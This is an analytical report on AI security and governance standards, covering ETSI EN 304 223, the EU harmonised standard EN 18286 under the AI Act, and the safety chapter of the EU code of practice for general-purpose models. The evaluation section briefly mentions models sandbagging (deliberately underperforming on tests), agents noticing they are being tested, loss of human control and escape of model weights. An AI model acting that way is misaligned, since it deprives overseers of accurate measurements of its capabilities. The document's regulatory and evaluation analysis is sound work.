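Much of the code was familiar to software companies, which already keep inventories, restrict access, issue patches and publish instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. The code extends these practices to training data, model weights and prompts. The government cut back requirements where no settled practice existed. Some respondents objected that the draft's testing provisions were too prescriptive and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The government reduced four provisions to two, and the published code does not mention red teaming.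 SC 42 has taken on the harder task of standardising red teaming in ISO/IEC 42119-7, which helps to explain why its work is slower.

ETSI's membership rules probably helped too. Companies can join directly, whereas at ISO and IEC they have to work through national committees. ETSI (2025) counts more than 900 member organisations from 62 countries, including private companies, universities and governments. Its committee on securing AI first met in December 2023. The committee had published 16 documents by May 2025, according to *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025), a slide presentation by its chair.

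The early consultation drew few responses from continental Europe. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK and 7%, or about five, were elsewhere in Europe. National bodies across Europe could object later, but by then the text was complete, and they left its provisions almost unchanged. This is a better criticism than the reasonable worry that ETSI's direct membership lets companies help write their own rules, because the government had weakened the testing rules before the text reached ETSI.

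### Security for the model, not from it

The standard protects AI systems from attackers but does not cover harm caused by the systems themselves. The government's consultation explicitly excluded safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI".

The standard requires developers to protect a model against tampering, but not to measure its hacking ability or set a risk threshold. A developer could therefore meet all the requirements and sell a model that writes effective malware for customers. The standard lists OpenAI's framework as background to its principle on secure design but adopts none of the framework's capability thresholds.

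The government left its safety institute and a planned law to deal with dangerous AI capabilities. The law, which Britain has not yet passed, would apply to the few companies building the most powerful models.

The standard and companies' safety frameworks both cover the theft of model weights, and several of the frameworks tighten security as models become more capable. The standard also applies to frontier models, but it requires only "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. It has no scale of security levels, so it provides no way to distinguish a company that could stop only an ordinary criminal from one that could stop a foreign intelligence service.

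None of the 72 provisions sets a numerical pass mark. An auditor could easily confirm that a company has published a vulnerability policy or released hashes for its model, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company has designed its system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", since the EN doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the attack success rate that would count as a failure.

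ETSI planned a separate specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that it was still in development. The EN requires no outside check and sets no penalty for non-compliance.

### A European standard without a presumption of conformity

Although it is called a European Standard, EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act without a Commission request and a citation in the Official Journal. Cadzow said in May 2025 that ETSI "has not been invited" to address the Commission's request for AI Act standards, which went to CEN and CENELEC. The standard has been in force in Estonia since 31 December 2025, and its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations.

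ETSI nevertheless promotes the EN as a way to support the Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems and says it lowers compliance costs, which may be true. ETSI has mapped its work to the Act, and according to Cadzow's slides, the April specification and other ETSI work together match most of the Act's requirements. According to the EN, its Developers can be "providers" under the Act and its System Operators can be "deployers". A company could use all this to organise its evidence, but would still have to persuade a regulator that the evidence satisfies the law.

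### Uptake

The clearest uptake so far has been by other standards bodies. Slovenia published the ETSI standard as a national standard on 6 January 2026, days after Estonia did. ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to a NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity and to Singapore's AI security guidelines, so a company already using one of those can see which requirements it still has to meet.

There is less evidence that companies and buyers are using the standard. ETSI's May 2026 article on the standard's reach describes wide participation in the drafting but names no certified company or public contract. Some respondents to the British consultation had asked for a certification scheme and for the government to promote the code through its own purchasing. The government replied that it was talking to certification firms about the ETSI work and coordinating with procurement officials, but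 it did not commit to either request.

The UK government had promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to mirror the ETSI text, but in May 2026 the code's page still showed no change since January 2025. The delay matters little in practice because the two texts are nearly identical.

ETSI's next step is a report on generative AI, which will apply the 13 principles to problems such as deepfakes, disinformation and copyright, with more prescriptive rules where necessary (ETSI, 2026). The report would cover some subjects that the British government excluded to keep the code narrow.

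## EN 18286: the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission cited EN 18286, a quality management standard, in the Official Journal. ETSI's security standard has no such citation. EN 18286 was the first standard cited under the EU AI Act, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

The Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems and put them on the market under their own name. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that the EU already regulates for safety, such as a lift or a medical device.

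### From the Act to the Official Journal

EN 18286 went through seven steps.

1. The Act sets the requirements. Articles 9 to 15 concern the system itself: risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and finally accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 concerns the provider, which must run a quality management system.
2. The Commission asks for standards. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that fitted the final text.
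3. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and its Working Group 2 drafted EN 18286. Seven Commission officials have observer status in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but don't draft or vote.
4. National standards bodies consult at home. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Countries could vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment.
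5. The national bodies take a final vote. It closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for EN 18286 in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
6. The Commission compares the text with the Act and with its own request.
7. The Commission cites the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and identifies the citation as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

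The last two steps took 94 days. A member state or the European Parliament can still formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

For the sixth step, the European Commission planned to use its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly meet that last criterion, since its draft had clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". This mismatch arises because Article 17 of the Act regulates the provider, not the product.

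The standard was written to cover only Article 17. If a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, regulators should presume that its quality management complies with that article, but not that the software ranks people fairly.

In a recital to its revised request, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But the Commission has treated Article 17 as something a standard can cover, both in the request and when it considered whether an existing international standard would suffice. Each harmonised standard under the Act has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, and that annex is a good place for a provider's lawyers to start.

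### What EN 18286 requires

In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality means compliance with everything the AI Act requires of a provider. In most industries, by contrast, a quality management system exists to give customers what they were promised.

The table lists the main requirements of Article 17 beside the draft's clauses on the same subjects. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples of what the firm with the ranking software might do.

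| Article 17 asks for | Draft clause | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law | 4.2–4.4 | List the rules that apply to hiring software and plan how to meet each one |
| Records | 4.5 | Keep documents that let an inspector reconstruct its decisions |
| Clear responsibilities | 5.3 | Name the manager who can stop a release |
| Risk management | 8.1 | Work out how the ranking could harm applicants |
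| Control of design, testing and validation | 8.3–8.4 | Decide before each release which tests to run and who signs them off |
| Data management | 8.5 | Record where the CVs used for training came from |
| Control of resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 | Check what the supplier of its language model has changed |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Collect results from employers and look for drift |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | Have a procedure ready for telling the authorities |

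Beyond these items, the draft has a short clause on environmental sustainability and one on planning for the possible failure of the quality system itself. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights an AI system may affect. The annex is "informative", meaning that it gives advice but sets no requirements.

Providers can build the new requirements into their existing quality processes instead of setting up a separate system for AI. A medical device maker, for example, probably already follows ISO 13485, the quality standard for that industry. The draft also lets small providers use simpler processes than large ones, as long as they keep the degree of protection the law requires.

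CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which describes the role of the European consumer organisation ANEC, promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard provides these safeguards only indirectly, because it governs the provider's procedures. How many qualified people the software may wrongly reject is a matter for standards on accuracy and bias that JTC 21 had not finished when the Commission cited EN 18286.

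For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an outside body. Once the duties apply, an authority can fine a provider for breaking them. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A provider can't be fined just for not following EN 18286, but if it does follow the standard, the authorities have to show that it doesn't comply with Article 17.

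### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count

ISO and IEC had already published a management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where it can.

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and decided that it couldn't use the standard, because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

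ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means its effect, good or bad, on the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not the organisation also suffers a loss.

The risk to a firm can be very different from the risk to the people its software affects. Suppose software that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects 200 qualified people with disabilities each year. One in a hundred finds out, complains and receives €10,000, so the fault costs the firm €20,000 a year, while fixing it would cost €300,000. A firm that measures risk against its own finances could record this as a small risk and accept it. Under the Act, the harm is that 200 people a year lose a fair chance at a job, however few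 of them complain.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, so a conscientious firm would find the 200 applicants under either standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide which of its activities the management system covers, and leave out listed controls if it gives reasons. A provider has no such choice about the Act's requirements, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove to a regulator that the provider has met them.

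A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse much of its documentation for EN 18286 and add what is missing. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, and another for ISO 9001, the general quality standard. The Commission's reasoning could help the EU if a trading partner complained at the WTO that Europe had passed over an international standard, since it amounts to an argument that the standard was inappropriate for the purpose.

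### The delays

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes with none of the standards ready |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
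| 2 August 2026 | Original start of duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned |

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They complained mainly about how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one was supposed to cover. These basic matters were still unsettled two months before the deadline. The request had given the committee less than two years, and the law it was supposed to explain was still changing for more than half of that time.

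The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

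Normally, experts use the comments from the enquiry to improve the draft, and countries then vote on the improved version. If that vote is skipped, the comments are held until the next edition, so a serious error could be published even if a country pointed it out when approving the draft. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty text in dealing with regulators.

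CEN-CENELEC replies that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, that it consulted the consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations, and that JTC 21 will start on the next version straight after publication. The Commission also assesses the text and can refuse to cite a bad one, which offers some protection. EN 18286 went to a formal vote, so this criticism applies to later standards.

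The Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead postponed the duties by 16 months for hiring, credit and the other listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, citing the late standards as a reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

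Because a committee with no power to change the law missed its deadline, people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The postponement is defensible, since without standards each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" data or "effective" oversight meant, and small firms would have had the least legal help. But it sets an awkward precedent, because some of the companies with experts on the committee would benefit from a later start and have now seen that slow drafting can lead to one. Nothing suggests that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

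### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay but had no plans at that stage to adopt common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

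Guidance is quicker to write, but it gives a company no presumption of conformity. The Commission's reluctance to write its own text still makes sense. It argues that the standards process reflects current technical practice and a consensus among industry and society. Its own officials would have had to answer the same questions with fewer specialists. Writing its own text while JTC 21 was still working would also have given the committee's unpaid experts a good reason to stop.

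### The standards still to come

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them.

| Area | Article of the Act | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, a draft in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282, a draft in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance, including bias | 10 | Not cited by October 2026 |
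| Logging | 12 | Not cited by October 2026 |
| Information for users | 13 | Not cited by October 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | Not cited by October 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | Not cited by October 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | Not cited by October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Not cited by October 2026 |

The dates for the two drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and from the cybersecurity entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

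EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk management standard moves at the same speed from May 2026, the Commission will cite it around May 2027, about seven months before the duties for listed uses begin. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but all of that time would be lost if the Commission sent back a weak text.

The order is unfortunate because a quality system is a set of procedures for making sure that other work gets done, and the standards describing most of that work don't exist yet. The hiring firm can set up its risk management procedure now, but it will have to guess what a good risk assessment contains and perhaps revise the procedure once the risk standard appears. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as part of "a broader suite", and the draft has an annex on how it is meant to connect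 with the other standards.

None of the ten areas covers thresholds for severe risks from frontier models. The EU handles general-purpose models through a separate code of practice, which doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees this process. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, while the standards have legal effect and concern fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

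The competing claims about domination of JTC 21 are hard to check. The European Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on who employs the committee's members. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation when using information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes.

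The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. "Independents" could include consultants paid by companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know who those consultants' clients are. A head count also doesn't show who has the time to write the text and attend every meeting.

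EN 18286 is a poor example of big companies getting their way. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted it. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group. The EU pays for much of this. For work on standards of every kind, ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the trade unions €366,000 and the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the AI work rather than take part in it.

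The Commission also defends the companies' presence, arguing that industry experts have the technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. CEN-CENELEC adds that JTC 21 has brought together the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Both points may be correct, but neither is a reason to keep experts' affiliations private. India's standards body publishes a list of its SC 42 experts and their employers, apparently without harming the work.

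### Who may read them

CEN and CENELEC rely on national members that sell standards. DIN (2026), the German member, offered the draft of EN 18286 in German and English from €149.80. ETSI, by contrast, provides its standards for free.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to justify selling harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated these standards as part of EU law. In March 2024, it ruled on the Commission's refusal to give two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, four standards on toys and nickel. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

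The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore doesn't apply to drafts. Minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never acquire legal effect, and the Commission says that releasing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

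The Commission's reasoning implies that EN 18286 has been part of EU law since 14 October 2026 and that anyone may ask the Commission for a copy. This helps small providers and rejected job applicants, but it falls short of free publication because the ruling concerned access to documents and did not abolish copyright in standards.

The argument about drafts is stronger in law than in practice. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the choices in it are about two years old and hard to reverse, so anyone who wants to influence them has to do so while the text is still a draft. The Commission points to the public enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment. The enquiry lets outsiders see what the committee has decided, but not which options it rejected or who argued against them.

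The Commission's account of which documents it holds is also a little strained. In August 2025 it refused a request for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, saying that the responsible department did not receive them directly. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials in that department can open the committee's folders on the online platform. The Commission says that CEN and CENELEC, rather than the Commission itself, hold the documents there.

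### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter to the president of the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked, among other things, how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process when the *James Elliott* judgment refers to "detailed monitoring" by the Commission. The Commission answered that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting but may not interfere in the technical content as long as a standard follows the law.

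In her decision of 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to get more openness from the organisations that write the standards, as her office announced two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

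The Commission broke no rule of good administration, but the complainant's main concern was serious enough for the Ombudsman to make a request. The Ombudsman can't enforce the request, and to act on it the Commission would have to persuade CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own rules. The Commission has some leverage because it funds part of their work on AI standards and decides whether to cite the results. It could, for instance, make publication of affiliations a condition of its next grant.

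## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

EN 18286 and the nine standards still to come are for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the AI Act. They have no harmonised standard for those duties, but they can instead follow a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

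Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

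### A code in place of a standard

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. Torchio and Goodger (2025) reported in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, that CEN and CENELEC were expected to take up to three years to write their standards. The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

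Following the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and the European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doubted that such a company had tested its model properly for hacking ability, the Office would have to prove that the company broke the law despite following the standard. A company that followed the code could point to the measures it took, but the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that followed neither would have to convince the Office that its own method was adequate.

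Signing still has advantages. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code. Nine of them led the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chairs said they had been appointed nine months earlier.

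The code's drafting process had nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged it adequate. National standards bodies had no vote. The experts finished ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. By comparison, the standard EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

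Drafting the code quickly made the process somewhat less open. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had privileged access to meetings and their own workshops, and report that US officials also tried to influence the text. Some of the experts involved complained that the Commission became less transparent in the final months. Torchio and Goodger also count whistleblower protection among the losses. The final text keeps a promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

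The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are among the 21. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach, and has to show compliance on copyright and transparency by other means. Meta signed nothing. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the detail. The Act doesn't mention free access for outside researchers to a version of the model with few safeguards, for example, and the code does. But Meta has the same legal duties as its competitors, and refusing the code leaves it with less certainty about how to meet them.

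### The safety chapter, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. They could apply, for example, to a company preparing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The company first writes a safety framework, as companies promised to do in Seoul, but the code prescribes what it must contain. The framework has to set out when the company will run quick tests during development, which levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards each level requires, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. At least once a year, the company has to assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. Each revision needs a changelog giving reasons, which would have made it harder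 for xAI and Google DeepMind to loosen their frameworks in 2025 without a clear explanation.

The company then identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A company also has to consider a longer list of risks, including major accidents, mental health, privacy and concentration of power, and decide which of these its model could cause on a systemic scale. Earlier drafts ranked risks in two classes, and critics objected that this made it optional to assess serious harms such as mass discrimination. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. Their praise seems too generous, since a company can still conclude that discrimination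 is not a systemic risk of its model, but can't conclude this about cyberattacks.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to break into hospitals. It tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets risk tiers, which have to be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or attackers defeat its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Anthropic removed a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026, but as a signatory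 of the code it is still committed to this one, though it still decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

The code sets a clearer minimum for security. The company has to protect the model's weights from insiders and from outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good infrastructure for attacks. ETSI's security standard doesn't specify what level of attacker to defend against. The code lets the company decide whether its model also needs protection from a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

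The commitment on responsibility divides risk management into four jobs: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can meet the commitment by assigning these jobs to a board committee, the executives in charge of the products, a risk officer with no product role, and an internal auditor. Companies must still decide what is "appropriate" for their size and risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

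The company must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release the model, includes all relevant test results and attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's answers from each evaluation. The report is due by the day of release, but the Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives a shorter version first. Torchio and Goodger consider this deadline dangerously late, because regulators may learn about a new capability only once the model is in use. They want companies to submit interim reports earlier, so that the Office can object before customers have the model.

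If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | Days after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

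### The evaluation appendix

Appendix 3 covers the tests behind all these decisions. It requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that a result is accurate in the test setting. A company can demonstrate it by using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions, keeping the questions out of the model's training data and reading transcripts. The software fault that lowered Llama 3.1's score by six points in Singapore's maths test was a failure of internal validity.

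A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. The company can document how the test environment differs from the real world. Even a perfectly graded test reveals little if the agent notices it is being tested, as some agents did in the safety institutes' joint exercise.

Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Independent evaluators can repeat the test, or the company can give its materials securely to the AI Office. Sharing materials securely is useful for tests about biological weapons, where publishing the questions could help an attacker.

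The glossary offers these methods as examples and sets no minimum sample size. Suppose a company sets its threshold for dangerous hacking ability at 30% of a set of 40 tasks, and its model solves eight, or 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same score, the interval would be about 16% to 24%. The required safety margin should keep a careful company from treating the 40-task result as a clear pass, but the code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

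Testers also have to elicit the model's full capabilities. They have to match the skills of the attackers in the company's scenarios and the tools that customers are likely to give the model. For example, if a scenario involves a gang that attacks hospitals and could retrain the model to remove its refusals, testing only the public version is not enough. Testers also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this elicitation requirement. The practices it records include flexible limits on text in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests.

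If a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, it must also test them, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The safety institutes' July 2026 guidance does not cover this testing. The test team needs relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. According to the appendix, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

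Both the company's own staff and external evaluators must test the model. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, management and operations, and free from its control when they reach conclusions. The company can skip the external tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

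A second group of evaluators gets free access after release. If these evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings. It also normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's 2025 study had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference, so this is a change for those that signed the code.

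Someone still has to decide which external evaluators are qualified and independent. In July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring them to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records positive feedback, questions and concerns, including suggestions on how to score financial and management independence. A scoring system could partly substitute for accreditation, which has no agreed method for model evaluations.

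The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, published on 27 November, the European Commission asks whether these evaluators should see unreleased models and internal logs, when a company may censor their findings, and whether a regulator should grade them. They could check how a company uses a model internally, months before any report reaches the Office.

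### What became of four Seoul promises

| Promise made in Seoul | Matching measure in the code | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Independent evaluation before release, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Which qualified evaluator to use and what to conclude from the results |
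| Assign roles and resources | Four named responsibilities across the board, executives and staff (Commitment 8) | How to fit these to its own structure |
| Publish information, and share more with governments | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary (Measures 1.4, 7.7 and 10.2) | What to remove from the public summary as commercially sensitive |

The largest gain is in outside evaluation, because a company now needs a reason for leaving outsiders out.

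Disclosure has improved more for the regulator than for the public. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks. The code requires them to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore make full disclosure to the AI Office while publishing less than it did before.

The code is least precise about thresholds. xAI and OpenAI could keep definitions of catastrophe that differ by hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as long as each company turned its definition into measurable tiers. According to the third draft, readers should not expect performance indicators in the final version. Most of the numbers in the chapter concern deadlines, encryption and hypothetical burglaries, and none sets the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous.

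The code requires companies to use "state of the art" methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. This requirement changes as methods improve, so it avoids going out of date within a year, as a standard that names a specific test might. It also means that a company can comply in March and fall short in September without changing anything, and that compliance depends heavily on the AI Office's view of current science.

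### No request for model standards

The third draft described the code as a possible "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard". The published safety chapter omits that sentence, and nobody has started work on such a standard. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission delayed standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the code first.

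That still appears to be its position. Its recent reports and workshops on responsibility and evaluators add detail to the code, and the European Commission's list of requested standards still has no entry for general-purpose models.

The delay makes sense while the methods are changing. A committee that had started in 2023 might have written a standard for chatbots just as developers turned to agents. Waiting also suits the Commission, which is freer to disagree with signatories because they have no presumption of conformity. For companies, the delay means that the Commission interprets the code, adds guidance to it and enforces the law behind it, with no independent standards body in between.

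### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to models, and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as for high-risk systems. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

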